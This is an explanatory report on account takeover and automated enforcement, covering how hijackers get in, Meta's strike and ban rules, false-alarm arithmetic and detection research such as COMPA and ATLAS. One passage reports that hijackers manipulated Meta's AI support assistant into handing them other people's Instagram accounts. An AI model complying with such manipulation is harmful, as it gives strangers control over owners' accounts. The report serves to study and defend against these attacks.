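# How automated enforcement should treat hijacked accounts

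## What a hijacked account is and how platforms enforce their rules

A hijacked account is a genuine online account that someone uses without permission from the person or organisation it belongs to. Security specialists also call it a compromised account, and call the seizure an account takeover. Takeovers happen on social networks, in games, on marketplaces, at banks and at AI services. Hijackers often use the account to break the platform's rules, such as by posting scam links or asking the owner's friends for money. Large platforms enforce those rules mostly with automated systems that penalise the account, so an owner who has already lost control of it to a hijacker can then have it banned by the platform.

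In an invented case, a retired teacher has kept an account on a social network for ten years, mostly for photographs of her garden, and has never broken a rule. One night at two, the account begins to post links to a fake investment site and send them to all 340 of her contacts. Automated filters recognise the site, and by morning the platform has permanently banned the account for fraud. She finds out when she tries to log in.

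With that one ban, the platform decided whether the posts broke a rule, who broke it, and what should happen to the account. The posts did break a rule, and software can establish that from the links alone. Deciding who broke it is called attribution, and it takes evidence about who was using the account that night, which the links do not provide. The platform had to act quickly whoever was responsible, because 340 people were receiving the links. It could have used containment, a reversible step that stops the harm without blaming anyone, such as ending every open session or freezing posting. Instead it chose a sanction, which is a penalty for a violation. A platform can contain an account without knowing who misused it, but it needs to know that before it can fairly sanction the owner.

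### Hijacked, fraudulent, sold, shared or copied

A hijacked account is one that someone has entered without the owner's permission. Meta's *Cybersecurity* policy, which binds users of Facebook and Instagram, bars people from entering another person's account by deception or "without explicit permission" from its owner. The definition does not depend on how the intruder got in or what they did once inside.

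A fraudulent account is one that somebody opened to break the rules. No innocent person owns it, so banning it takes nothing from anyone who deserved to keep it. Identity fraud complicates this a little. Lipson (2026), in *ID theft and stolen accounts were big in 2025*, describes it as using an innocent person's details to get a service such as a bank account or a phone contract. That person is also a victim, but never had the account and wants the provider to close it, whereas the retired teacher wants hers back.

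A bad-faith user is an owner who knowingly breaks the rules, whether or not the account has ever been hijacked. Someone can suffer a real takeover in March and post scam links themselves in June. "Hijacked" therefore describes an account only during the takeover window, the period when the hijacker could act through it, and does not excuse anything the owner did before or after.

Sold accounts are harder to classify. An owner who sells a login has given the buyer permission, usually against the platform's terms, and can't easily claim innocence if the buyer runs scams. But hijackers also sell accounts. After an attack on Instagram in 2026, many prominent accounts reportedly went up for sale on the dark web, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse*. Those accounts remained hijacked no matter how often they were resold, because their owners never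 agreed to give them up. The two cases can look the same to the platform, since both involve an old account with a new user and a sudden change in behavior.

Couples, families and small businesses commonly share logins, often in breach of the terms of service, but people who use an account with the owner's permission are not hijackers. The owner can withdraw that permission. A former partner who still knows the password and logs in after the owner has told them to stop is a hijacker, even though they didn't steal the password.

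An impersonating copy is a new account that someone opens with the owner's name and photograph, without accessing the owner's own account. The remedy is to remove the copy and leave the original alone, even though friends may say the owner "got hacked". Meta uses separate tools to find such copies, and Meta (2026) reports that newer AI systems helped cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%.

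### How hijackers get in

Phishing uses a message or web page that imitates a trusted one to trick an account's owner into entering a password. Some phishers pose as the platform's support staff. SC Media's *FBI warns of rising sextortion attacks targeting social media users* (2026) lists fake customer service, fake login pages and leaked passwords among the methods in an FBI warning of August 2026.

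When criminals obtain one site's password list, they try the same usernames and passwords on other sites, which works because people reuse passwords. Someone who uses one password everywhere can lose several accounts after a breach at a shop they had forgotten about.

Malware on the owner's device can let a hijacker into the account without the password. After a user logs in, the service stores a small file on the device to keep them logged in. A hijacker who copies that file can continue the owner's session, often without a password prompt or a second security check.

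In a SIM swap, the criminal gets a phone company to move the owner's number to another SIM card and then receives the security codes that services send by text message.

Account recovery, the procedure for owners who have lost access, can also let in anyone who can pass as the owner. In the Instagram attack, hijackers got Meta's AI support assistant to give them control of other people's accounts. According to Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), Meta blamed the verification checks around the assistant, not the AI model. In such a case, as in a SIM swap, the owner may have made no mistake.

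### How a violation becomes a penalty

Enforcement starts with a flag. Some flags come from classifiers, which are statistical models trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a post is to be, say, a scam. Others come from fixed rules, such as a limit on how many strangers an account may message in an hour. Platforms increasingly add large language models, which can compare a post with the text of a policy and take more of the context into account. User reports supply further flags, and human reviewers handle part of the work. Meta plans to go further towards automation: in Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company describes a phased move to "AI-first enforcement" wherever the new systems consistently outperform the old ones, with people still making the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. ("Disabling" is Meta's word for a ban.)

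A flag may concern content, like the link to the investment site, or behaviour, like 340 messages in ten minutes. Either way, the system records the violation against the account. Meta's *Account Integrity* policy allows it to remove "accounts that are used to egregiously or persistently violate our policies", which covers the teacher's account because the wording does not specify who used it. The policy also allows Meta to act on accounts whose activity points to "a clear violating purpose", and to disable other accounts that belong to the same owner. It mentions compromised accounts in a list of situations in which Meta may ask for more information to establish who owns an account.

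Meta has two tracks of penalties, which the Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes. Meta created the Board to review its moderation decisions, and this was the Board's first ruling on a permanent ban. The user in the case was plainly acting in bad faith and had threatened a journalist.

The ordinary track is a system of strikes. A strike is a recorded violation that counts towards heavier penalties. Meta does not issue one for every post that it removes: severity and context matter, and most violations stop counting if the post is more than 90 days old. On Facebook the usual ladder, according to Meta's *Restricting accounts*, looks like this:

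| Strikes | Usual consequence on Facebook |
|---|---|
| 1 | Warning |
| 2–6 | Loss of some features, such as posting in groups, for a limited time |
| 7 | No posting or commenting for one day |
| 8 | The same for three days |
| 9 | The same for seven days |
| 10 or more | The same for 30 days |

Users who keep breaking the rules after that lose their accounts. More serious violations bring extra restrictions from the first strike, and the Board describes a separate ban threshold for severe strikes. Meta also counts strikes on Instagram but does not suspend accounts there. It told the Board that the only restriction it applies there short of a ban is to block live broadcasting. All strikes expire after one year, according to Meta's *Counting strikes*. The threshold for removal is unclear, because Meta's *Disabling accounts* puts both the 30-day restriction and possible removal at five strikes.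 The Board criticised this contradiction.

This track suits an owner who can read a warning and behave better. Meta lets users clear some strikes by studying the policy they broke, and Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* cites survey results suggesting that a substantial portion of them had not known the rule. The retired teacher has nothing to learn from such a course. She was asleep when the warnings arrived, and the hijacker had no reason to care about them. The number of strikes she receives depends partly on how Meta counts them. Meta may count several posts as one strike if it removes them together without a notice for each, so thirty scam posts could leave her with a single warning or a much heavier penalty. Meta promises to cancel a strike when it finds that the content followed the rules after all, but this usual ground for cancellation doesn't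 help her because the scam links broke the rules.

On the other track, Meta can ban an account after a single violation that it judges egregious, an approach the Board calls "one and done". Meta's standard example is posting child sexual exploitation content. Threats that create a genuine risk of physical harm can also qualify, as can dealing in high-risk drugs and human exploitation. Meta makes these assessments case by case, outside the strike count, and weighs broad factors such as "user behavior and recent activity".

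This track is more dangerous for a hijacked owner, because a single post during the takeover is enough to trigger enforcement without warning. A clean ten-year record doesn't guarantee protection, and the recent activity that a reviewer weighs may be entirely the hijacker's. Some members of the public told the Board that Meta had disabled their accounts after strangers took them over.

### Two kinds of error

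Any system that sorts cases into "violation" and "no violation" can make two kinds of error. A false positive occurs when the system flags a post or an account that broke no rule, and a false negative occurs when it misses a real violation. Meta calls false positives "over-enforcement mistakes". When a platform sets its classifier to act on weaker evidence, false negatives become rarer and false positives more common. Requiring stronger evidence has the opposite effect. Only a better classifier or more information can reduce both. Meta claims to have reduced both with an AI system that looks for adult sexual solicitation. It says that in early tests the system caught twice as much violating content as the human review teams, and the rate of mistakes fell by more than 60%.

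When violations are rare, even a detector with a low error rate can wrongly flag many people. Suppose that 1,000 accounts in a million are breaking a rule, and that a detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 990 offenders and 9,990 innocent accounts. Only about one in eleven flagged accounts has broken the rule, so a platform that bans on the flag alone will mostly ban innocent people.

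What counts as an error also depends on what the system is meant to detect. A filter for scam links was right to flag the teacher's account, and her case would improve its accuracy score. But if the ban was meant to remove people who commit fraud, it was a false positive. For a system that detects takeovers, a false positive is locking out an owner because she logged in from a hotel abroad, and a false negative is mistaking a hijacker for the owner. A platform can therefore publish excellent figures for its content filters without knowing how many owners of hijacked accounts it punishes.

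### How common takeover is

The available figures each count something different, and none of them separates out the owners whom a platform went on to ban.

The closest official count for everyday accounts comes from Britain. Report Fraud, the national reporting service, received 44,355 reports of account hacking in the year to 31 March 2026, according to The Record's *UK account-hack losses surge as new reporting system exposes hidden cases*. The figure comes from a City of London Police (2026) assessment of victims in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. It covers email and social media accounts, and 4ni's *Passkeys Urged As Hacked Account Losses Jump 417%* (2026) adds gaming, streaming, travel and delivery accounts. About one in twenty victims (2,325) reported losing money, a total of £6.3 million. Reported losses rose 417% from the year before, but the police attribute much of the increase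 to the new reporting service. The count is probably too low, because reporting is voluntary and victims who report a scam without knowing that it involved a hijacked account are counted in the fraud figures instead.

Companies record more cases than victims do. Cifas runs a British database where members such as banks and phone companies file fraud cases. Its *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at more than 444,000. Fintech Intel reports that over 78,000 of these, or 18%, were takeovers, and that mobile phone products were the most common target. Identity fraud accounted for 54%. Another 106,000 cases were "misuse of facility", the database's term for customers who abuse their own accounts, according to RegTech Analyst's *Fraud rises 6% as identity crime dominates UK cases*. That category grew by 43% in a year and takeover by 6%, so a firm that assumed every suspicious customer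 was a hijacking victim would often be wrong.

American figures are narrower. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints from the public, lists approximately 4,700 account takeover complaints for 2025, with losses of $359.7 million, or about $76,500 per complaint. The losses are so large because the category covers bank, payroll and health savings accounts, which the FBI's earlier notice, *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025), lists. It does not cover hijacked Instagram profiles. The counts are also somewhat inconsistent, since that notice, from November 2025, already gave more than 5,100 complaints, though with smaller losses. The annual report counts SIM swaps separately, with 971 complaints and $17.4 million in losses.

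The only firm number from the platforms concerns a single incident. Meta's filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected by the abuse of Instagram's recovery tool, which began on 17 April 2026 and was discovered by Meta on 31 May. Android Authority, citing the New York Times, reports that about 34,000 users were affected in some way and roughly 20,000 accounts were compromised. In six weeks, this one weakness produced nearly half as many victims as the number of people who reported a hacked account of any kind to Report Fraud in a year, though the comparison is loose because Meta's victims were spread over many countries.

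## Detecting a sudden change in how an account behaves

Most people use their accounts in fairly regular ways. A retired teacher might post about her garden in the afternoon, in English, from her phone, and rarely link to anything. A platform can keep a statistical record of such habits, called a behavioural profile, and compare new activity with it. If her account sent links to an investment site to all 340 of her contacts at two in the morning, that would be a behavioural break, a sudden departure from the profile. The platform can detect the break from data it already holds, before anyone reports a hijacking.

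The method goes back to a program called COMPA. Egele, Stringhini and colleagues presented it in *COMPA* (2013) as the first built to find hijacked accounts on social networks rather than fake ones. They extended it to individual, prominent accounts in *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (2015). Their data are old, with Twitter messages from 2011 and Facebook posts from 2007 to 2009, but they published every step of the calculation, which platforms don't do for their own systems.

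### How COMPA scores a message

COMPA builds a profile of an account from its past messages. If the account has posted fewer than ten, COMPA builds no profile and checks nothing. It models seven features of each message and gives each feature a weight.

| Feature | What COMPA records | Weight on Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The application that sent the message | 3.3 |
| Direct interaction | The users whom the message addresses | 1.4 |
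| Links | The sites to which it links | 0.96 |
| Time | The hour of day | 0.88 |
| Language | The language of the text | 0.58 |
| Topic | Labels such as hashtags | 0.39 |
| Proximity | Whether the recipient is in the same local network | Not used |

For each feature, COMPA counts how often each value has occurred in the account's past messages and scores a new message from 0 (normal) to 1 (highly unusual). For time, source and language, which every message has, a value the account has never produced scores 1, a value at least as common as the average value scores 0, and anything in between scores 1 minus its share of past messages.

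Suppose that an account has posted 12 messages in English and 9 in German. There are 21 messages and two languages, so the average is 21 ÷ 2 = 10.5. English is above it and scores 0. German is below it and scores 1 − 9/21, or about 0.57. Russian is new and scores 1. (The printed formula divides by the number of messages instead of the number of languages. That would always give an average of 1, so no language seen before could ever look unusual. The researchers' own example uses 10.5.)

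COMPA averages each hour's post count with the counts for the hours before and after, so that someone who usually posts at 8:55 doesn't look suspicious for posting at 9:05.

Links, topics and direct interactions need a different rule because many messages have none. A value the account has used before scores 0, and a new value scores the share of past messages that lacked the feature. If the teacher has put links in only 20 of her 400 posts, a link to a site she has never linked to before scores 380/400, or 0.95. For a news agency that includes a link in every post, a link to a new site would score 0.

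COMPA multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. If the total exceeds a threshold, the message violates the profile. A learning algorithm chose the Twitter weights from 5,236 labelled messages, only 94 of them malicious. The highest possible total is 7.51, and the source accounts for 44% of it.

In the teacher's case, the score depends heavily on the source of the post. This assumes that she always uses the phone app, that the hijacker posts through the website, and that 60% of her past posts addressed nobody in particular. A scam post to a contact she has never addressed then scores 3.3 for the source, 0.84 for the interaction, 0.91 for the link and 0.88 for the hour, a total of about 5.9. If the hijacker installs the same app, the total drops to 2.6.

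Egele and colleagues argue that it is hard for a hijacker to fake the source of a post, because the network itself attaches the name of the application. To post from an iPhone app, a hijacker would have to log in to each victim's account on a real iPhone. That is a serious obstacle for someone running thousands of accounts, but not for someone who wants only one.

### What the tests found

To test COMPA on ordinary users, the researchers built profiles for 64,368 randomly chosen Twitter accounts over 44 days and checked a new message from each. Of these messages, 2,606 (4%) violated their account's profile. The researchers set aside 415 that came from well-known applications, read the other 2,191, and found no sign of malicious activity that COMPA had missed.

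The 4% is a false-alarm rate, the share of innocent messages that set off an alarm. Egele and colleagues call it a false discovery rate, but that term means the share of alarms that are wrong. At a 4% false-alarm rate, a person who posts 25 times a month would trigger about one false alarm a month on average. The researchers considered this rate far too high for practical use.

They therefore had COMPA flag ordinary accounts only in groups. It collects messages from the same hour that share four consecutive words or a link, and counts how many violate their senders' profiles. In a group of *n* messages, the share of violations has to exceed

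max(0.1, 0.82 − 0.005*n*).

COMPA's threshold is 0.77 for a group of 10 messages, 0.67 for 30, and 0.1 for 144 or more. The threshold falls as the group grows because a large number of near-identical messages is suspicious in itself. COMPA has to make exceptions for popular applications, such as running trackers, that post the same template for all their users.

When a group passes the threshold, COMPA labels every account in it as hijacked, including those whose message fitted their profile. A group of 30 could include as many as nine such accounts. The method also can't catch a hijacker who sends one message from one ordinary account, such as a request to a friend for money.

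Over three months in 2011, the researchers ran COMPA on 1.4 billion public Twitter messages, about a tenth of all those posted. When it grouped messages by their text, it flagged 343,229 accounts. The researchers judged 12,382 of these, or 3.6%, to be mistakes. This false discovery rate is low, but it is based on the researchers' own reading of sample accounts, not on confirmation from the owners.

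Three months later, only 24% of the messages COMPA had flagged were still online, compared with 82% of those in groups it had cleared. Yet 96.2% of the accounts behind the flagged messages still existed, and Twitter had suspended just 0.6%. This supports the judgement that most of these accounts were hijacked, because genuine owners would be expected to delete the posts and keep their accounts.

A single false message from a prominent account can do great damage. On 23 April 2013, hijackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report that an explosion at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 share index fell by 1%, temporarily wiping out $136 billion. The time and language of the message were normal for the account, but the hijackers posted it through Twitter's website and included no link. The news agency normally posted through an application called SocialFlow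 and included a link.

Companies and news organisations often post so regularly that COMPA can judge their messages one at a time. The researchers checked the latest 100 messages from each of 78 such accounts. Twenty-eight accounts had no violations and 20 had only one or two. But the Guardian had 47, so COMPA would have treated almost half of the newspaper's recent messages as a hijacker's work. The researchers suspect several people with different applications and styles were running the account.

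COMPA detected the hijacks of the Associated Press, Fox News Politics, Skype and Yahoo News accounts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers set the threshold to catch those four. The accounts were also easy cases, since three had no violations in their latest 100 messages and Yahoo News had one.

A staged hijack provides a more independent test. In July 2013, twelve strange messages appeared on the account of the restaurant chain Chipotle, and news sites reported a takeover. The messages differed from COMPA's profile of the account only in addressing no other users, so COMPA raised no alarm. Three days later Chipotle admitted that it had faked the hijacking for publicity. COMPA was right largely because the staff had used their usual application, SocialEngage. Messages from a real hijacker who got into the company's SocialEngage account would have matched the profile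 in that respect too.

### Why most alarms can be false

Hijacked accounts, like rule-breaking ones, are so rare that false alarms far outnumber correct ones. For example, a platform might have 100 million accounts, 10,000 of which are hijacked today. If it checks each account once with a detector that catches 96% of hijacked accounts and wrongly flags 4% of the others, it will correctly flag 9,600 accounts and wrongly flag about 4 million.

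| | Accounts | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked | 10,000 | 9,600 |
| Not hijacked | 99,990,000 | 3,999,600 |
| Total | 100,000,000 | 4,009,200 |

Only about one alarm in 400 is correct. If the platform locked every flagged account, it would shut out four million owners to stop fewer than ten thousand hijackers. To make half the alarms correct, it would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 4% to just under 0.01%.

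The 4% comes from COMPA's test on ordinary accounts, and the 96% is too high. When Egele and colleagues used lists of malicious links to find 41 posts from hijacked accounts, only 33 (about 80%) departed from the owners' profiles.

The assumed number of hijackings may also be too high. *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, 2014) reports an average of nine manual hijackings a day per million active Google accounts in 2012 and 2013. The paper calls a hijacking manual when a person works through the account by hand, rather than using software to abuse accounts in bulk. At that rate, the imaginary platform would have 900 cases a day, and only one alarm in about 4,600 would be correct.

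Requiring a second signal can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the platform with 10,000 hijacked accounts acts only when another check also raises an alarm, and this check catches 90% of hijackings and wrongly flags 1% of other accounts. If the two checks err independently, 8,640 correct alarms and 39,996 false ones remain, so more than one in six is correct. COMPA's grouping rule works this way, using similar messages from other accounts as the second signal.

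False alarms often occur together. An owner who buys a new phone on holiday abroad will log in from an unfamiliar device, in an unfamiliar location and at odd hours, so three alarms may be little better evidence of a hijacking than one.

### Signals from logins, devices and sessions

COMPA could use only data visible to outsiders, but a platform also knows how each user connects. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) lists what a login record can contain: the time, the device type and operating system, the browser and its plugins, and whether the user gave a password or some stronger proof. The record can also include the IP address, which identifies an internet connection and gives a rough location.

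The device's history with the account is especially useful. *AdaptAuth* (2025) proposes recording when a device first appeared, how often it has logged in successfully, and whether it still holds a cookie, a small file left by an earlier session. A phone that has logged in 300 times over two years probably belongs to the owner. A cookie is weaker evidence because malware can copy it, and *AdaptAuth* describes session theft as one of the easiest ways into an account.

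Two signals can be enough for a useful check. In *Server-side Second Factors*, Freeman (2016) tested a model on real LinkedIn logins using only the IP address and the identifying text the browser sends. The model compares how likely that combination would be if the owner were logging in with how likely it would be if an attacker were. Freeman, who led LinkedIn's anti-abuse engineering, reports good accuracy, and the model works even for a new service with no records of past takeovers.

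Google had already chosen to focus mainly on the login. It scored every attempt, and if one looked suspicious, it asked for a code from the owner's phone or the answer to a question. Bursztein and colleagues accepted that this would sometimes bother genuine users, because an extra question is only a small inconvenience. They considered analysing behaviour inside the account a necessary last resort, because by then the hijacker has already seen the owner's email and contacts.

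They were also cautious because what manual hijackers did inside an account was "not very different from what normal users do". The hijackers searched the inbox, read messages, set up filters, and changed passwords and recovery details, as owners also do. On average, they spent three minutes deciding whether an account was worth exploiting. It will be hard to detect such hijackers in time by comparing their actions with a profile of ordinary use.

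According to Slate's report on a study by Bursztein and colleagues, hijacked accounts sent only 25% more emails than before, but to 630% more distinct recipients. A profile that counts recipients would clearly show a change that a count of messages might miss. The researchers also found that in a sample from November 2012, hijackers had set a different reply address on 26% of the accounts, so that the hijackers would receive the replies from the victims' friends.

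A login check does not stop a hijacker who has copied a session cookie, so the platform has to keep checking after login. Zhang, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Based Identity Fraud Detection*, reviewed 43 papers and found that all the methods for continuous checking relied on detecting unusual user behaviour. They describe systems that also monitor the device and the surroundings, and that suspend access and ask for further proof of identity when something looks wrong.

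Meta describes its current system in broad terms in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025). It says it analyses many signals in real time to tell users from attackers, blocks suspicious logins, and has become better at recognising an owner's usual device and locations. It reports that new account hacks on Facebook and Instagram fell by more than 30% in a year.

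That is encouraging, but Meta doesn't explain how it counts hacks or how much of the fall came from detection. It also doesn't report how many owners the system wrongly stops. The announcement came four months before hijackers began to abuse Instagram's recovery tool.

In some cases a platform can ask the owner whether a change is legitimate. Meta (2026) announced that WhatsApp would warn users when behavioural signals suggest that a request to link a new device to their account might be suspicious. The warning shows where the request comes from. A false alarm here takes only a few seconds of the owner's time, so the platform can tolerate many more of them than if each one locked an account.

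### Following a device from one account to another

A system that checks each account separately can miss a criminal who enters many accounts from the same device or connection. The American bank Capital One developed ATLAS to use such links. According to *Spatio-Temporal Directed Graph Learning for Account Takeover Fraud Detection* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Byron and colleagues, 2025), the bank's existing model, a large collection of decision trees, scored each online session separately. Both systems score sessions in which a customer attempts something risky, such as transferring money.

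ATLAS treats each session as a point in a network. It links an earlier session to a later one if they share an account, a device or an IP address. It keeps only the most recent links within a fixed period, partly because the bank has less than a quarter of a second to produce a score. It then adds four facts about the earlier sessions:

- how many have a known outcome
- how many of those were fraudulent
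- the proportion that were fraudulent
- whether there was at least one fraud

A neural network combines all this with the features of the session and its neighbours to produce a risk score from 0 to 1.

ATLAS scores risk using only the outcomes known at the time. Suppose a device empties one person's bank account on Monday and the bank confirms the fraud on Wednesday. If the same device opens a teacher's account on Friday, ATLAS can raise the risk score even though the password is correct and the transfer is small. If the bank doesn't confirm the first fraud until the following week, ATLAS can't use that evidence on Friday. Its tests follow the same rule, which makes the results more realistic.

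The researchers trained ATLAS on eight months of sessions, adjusted it on two and tested it on five. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen fraudulent session a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Existing decision-tree model | 79.83% |
| ATLAS without earlier fraud outcomes | 82.27% |
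| ATLAS with earlier fraud outcomes | 84.46% |

The full ATLAS system improved on the old model by 5.8% in relative terms. The paper's headline figure of 6.38% applies to only one of the two segments of the data. The old model ranked a fraudulent and a legitimate session in the wrong order about 20 times in 100, and ATLAS did so 15 to 16 times. Despite this gain, ATLAS is still far too unreliable to prove a hijacking by itself.

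The paper also claims a reduction of more than 50% in "customer friction", meaning extra checks on legitimate customers. It gives no table or absolute numbers to support this.

*Dual-Scale Relational Graph Transformers for Ecosystem-Aware Fraud Detection* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a successor called HERMES on more than 130 million sessions from a large American financial institution. HERMES adds daily information about fraud across the whole institution, so the same pattern can count for more during a wave of attacks. Compared with the system in use, it caused 44.44% less friction when catching the same share of fraud, and caught 24.66% more fraud when flagging the same share of sessions.

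Both figures are relative to the old system. If that system wrongly challenged 90 customers for each fraud it caught, HERMES would challenge 50, or five if the old system challenged nine. The researchers don't publish the underlying rates, so outsiders can't tell which example is closer to the truth.

Social networks could build similar graphs but would find it harder to learn from the results. Banks discover many frauds because customers complain about missing money, while a social network may never find out whether an alarm was correct. Shared connections also create false links, since the teacher might use the same café Wi-Fi as a criminal or live in the same block of flats.

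### Newer ways to measure behaviour

*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) develops COMPA's idea of comparing an account with its own past. The method turns an account's posts, replies, reposts and pauses into a string of symbols, cuts the string into segments, and measures how much each segment differs from the earlier ones on a scale from 0 to 1.

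Most distances for human accounts were between 0.1 and 0.3, so people do change, but usually not by much. Automated accounts varied more, with some hardly changing and others changing drastically. A classifier that used only these measures of change scored 0.86 at telling people from bots, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Botometer, an established tool that uses more than 1,000 features, scored 0.92. The study covered bots and coordinated campaigns but not hijacked accounts, so it can't show how many takeovers the method would catch.

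Detection also needs to be fast, because a hijacker can do most of the damage in the first few minutes. In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) studied 12,064 Reddit users, including 99 accounts linked to a Russian propaganda organisation. They trained one classifier on how users acted, such as whether they started new threads or replied to existing ones, and another on what they wrote. After only three actions, the behaviour classifier scored 91.4% and the text classifier scored 74.2%.

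Detection within three actions would be fast enough to stop many takeovers. However, the classifier had learned to distinguish a particular group of propagandists from other people, which is a different task from noticing that one person has replaced another. Schneider and colleagues say their method can fail on hijacked accounts.

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes StyloCPA, a system that uses a language model to look for sudden shifts in an account's writing style. The survey treats such a shift as a sign that the owner has sold the account or handed it over to software. A hijacking could produce the same shift, so the platform would still have to work out who was writing. The system might also miss an AI that imitates the owner well.

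### Accounts that profiles fit badly

All these methods work best for someone who uses an account often, alone and in much the same way every week. New accounts have no past habits to compare against. Egele and colleagues found that COMPA raised fewer false alarms as the number of past messages grew. They argue that accounts with fewer than ten messages pose little threat, since they can contribute little to a large scam campaign. The threat to the network may be small, but the owner of a new account is still left without protection.

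An old account that its owner rarely uses has a similar problem, and a worse one once the hijacker starts posting, because it can then look like an account created by a fraudster. Egele and colleagues ran a spam-account detector on 94,272 accounts that COMPA had flagged as hijacked. The detector classified 152 of them as created by spammers, but closer inspection showed that 100 of these were hijacked genuine accounts. Their owners had posted so little that the hijacker's messages dominated the record.

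Shared accounts have the same problem as the Guardian's. If a couple share a login and one of them travels for work, the account may switch between two phones, two cities and two styles of writing every week. The platform will keep challenging authorized users if its threshold is strict, but may mistake an intruder for a member of the household if it is loose. Keeping a separate profile for each regular user might help, but the platform would first have to learn which users the owner had approved.

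An owner's behaviour also changes when they move abroad, switch phones, learn a language or take up new interests. *A Systematic Review of Context- and Behavior-Aware Adaptive Authentication in Mobile Environments* (2025) examined 41 studies and found that false positives affected 38.1% of implementations, while few systems could adjust to gradual changes in behaviour. But a profile that updates quickly can also adapt to the habits of a patient hijacker, and the real owner's behaviour may then trigger the alarm when they get back in.

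## Telling a hijacked owner from a rule-breaker

A behavioural break is evidence that something about an account has changed, but much weaker evidence of who changed it. If the retired teacher's account suddenly sends investment links from an unknown phone, a stranger may have her password, her nephew may have borrowed it, or she may have bought a new phone and started committing fraud. The platform's records could look the same in all three cases. Pöhn and Lüken (2025) point out in *Got Ya!* that a log can record a successful login but typically can't show whether the account's assigned user made it.

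Better anomaly detection does not solve this problem. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (Drew, Brautbar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the security company CrowdStrike built to catch people misusing its products, some of them through stolen logins. The researchers found that a rare corporate VPN, a service that routes traffic through another network, could raise the anomaly score even though it pointed to a legitimate user. They had to add a separate judgement about whether an unusual event was also suspicious.

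### Seven hard cases

An account sale can look like a hijacking in the platform's records, including the changed recovery details. Beluri, Acharya and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, found accounts worth more than $64 million in total for sale, at a median price of $157. Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin (2025), in *Chameleon Channels*, followed 4,641 YouTube channels listed for sale and found that 1,024 changed identity within about five months. The handle, title and description typically changed over about 36 hours. Of these channels, 53% later covered subjects that YouTube's policies regulate, such as politics and cryptocurrency, though the researchers didn't check whether the videos broke any rule.

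A new name is weak evidence by itself. In a wider sample, Cuevas and colleagues' software classified only about a third of the channels with a new handle as having changed identity. The marketplace Fameswap provides a better clue because it makes sellers prove they control an account by placing a random code in its profile. If the code appears while the account is still being used from the owner's usual phone, a sale is more likely than a hijacking.

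A relative who knows the password may use the family tablet on the home connection, so the platform detects no change in device or location. Whether this is a hijacking depends on whether the owner gave permission, which login records don't show. Wikipedia's blocking policy allows an emergency block when someone other than the person who registered an account appears to be using it. That is a sensible way to stop damage, but it would also apply to a man who posts from his wife's account at her request.

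A new social media manager has permission but may work from another city, at other hours and in another style. The platform can check whether the owner invited the manager from a familiar device before the new activity began. This isn't conclusive, because a hijacker who has taken over the owner's session can send invitations too.

If the owner might just be travelling, the platform can ask for more proof, such as confirming an email address, before it decides anything. *Pump Up Password Security!* (2022) calls this risk-based authentication. If the user passes the check, a takeover is less likely, unless the hijacker also controls the email account.

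An owner who joins a new political cause, or a shop that starts selling abroad, can change what an account posts without changing how they log in. The change will trigger an alarm if the account's profile is based on content, but not if it is based on devices.

Some owners fake hijackings, as Chipotle's staff did in 2013. They didn't disguise the application they posted from, but a more careful owner could borrow a phone, log in from another network and change the recovery address before posting.

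The owner and the hijacker can also use the account at the same time. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (2019) documents this on Turkish Twitter, where attackers used thousands of accounts to push slogans into the list of trending topics. The attackers usually deleted their tweets within ten minutes, while many owners kept tweeting as normal. The researchers examined 1,031 of the accounts and found 486 that seemed to belong to real people. They suspected that most or all of these were hijacked, mainly because the deleted tweets contradicted the owners' politics. For example, 43 accounts in a group that openly supported the opposition had posted and deleted a hashtag declaring love for President Erdoğan. The researchers contacted 13 owners outside Twitter and confirmed that attackers had partial control of their accounts, which some of the owners hadn't known.

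### The 2014 Twitter study

Thomas, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Consequences of Connectivity*, tried to separate hijacked accounts from fraudulent ones across most of Twitter. COMPA had compared each account with its own past. Thomas and colleagues objected that behaviour also changes when people travel or install new apps, and they looked instead at what happened to groups of similar tweets afterwards. They worked in four steps:

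1. They collected 8.7 billion tweets from 168 million users between January and October 2013, an estimated 61% of all tweets containing links.
2. They grouped tweets that shared a link or had nearly the same text. To compare two texts, they cut each into overlapping three-character pieces and divided the number of pieces in common by the number of different pieces in total, looking for a result of about 0.8. They then merged groups with many of the same users, which left 16,206 clusters.
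3. A month after the collection ended, they sampled 1,000 tweets and 1,000 users from each cluster and asked Twitter's systems which of them still existed.
4. They trained a classifier to sort the clusters by the answers, along with details such as the number of languages and applications in each cluster.

The method assumes that victims, or Twitter on their behalf, delete the spam and keep the account, whereas Twitter suspends accounts that spammers created.

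| Type of cluster | What usually happened later | Clusters | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meme (ordinary popular content) | Tweets and accounts stayed up | 10,792 | 17.3 million |
| Hijacked accounts | Tweets disappeared, accounts stayed | 2,661 | 13.9 million |
| Fraudulent accounts | Twitter suspended the accounts | 2,753 | 4.7 million |

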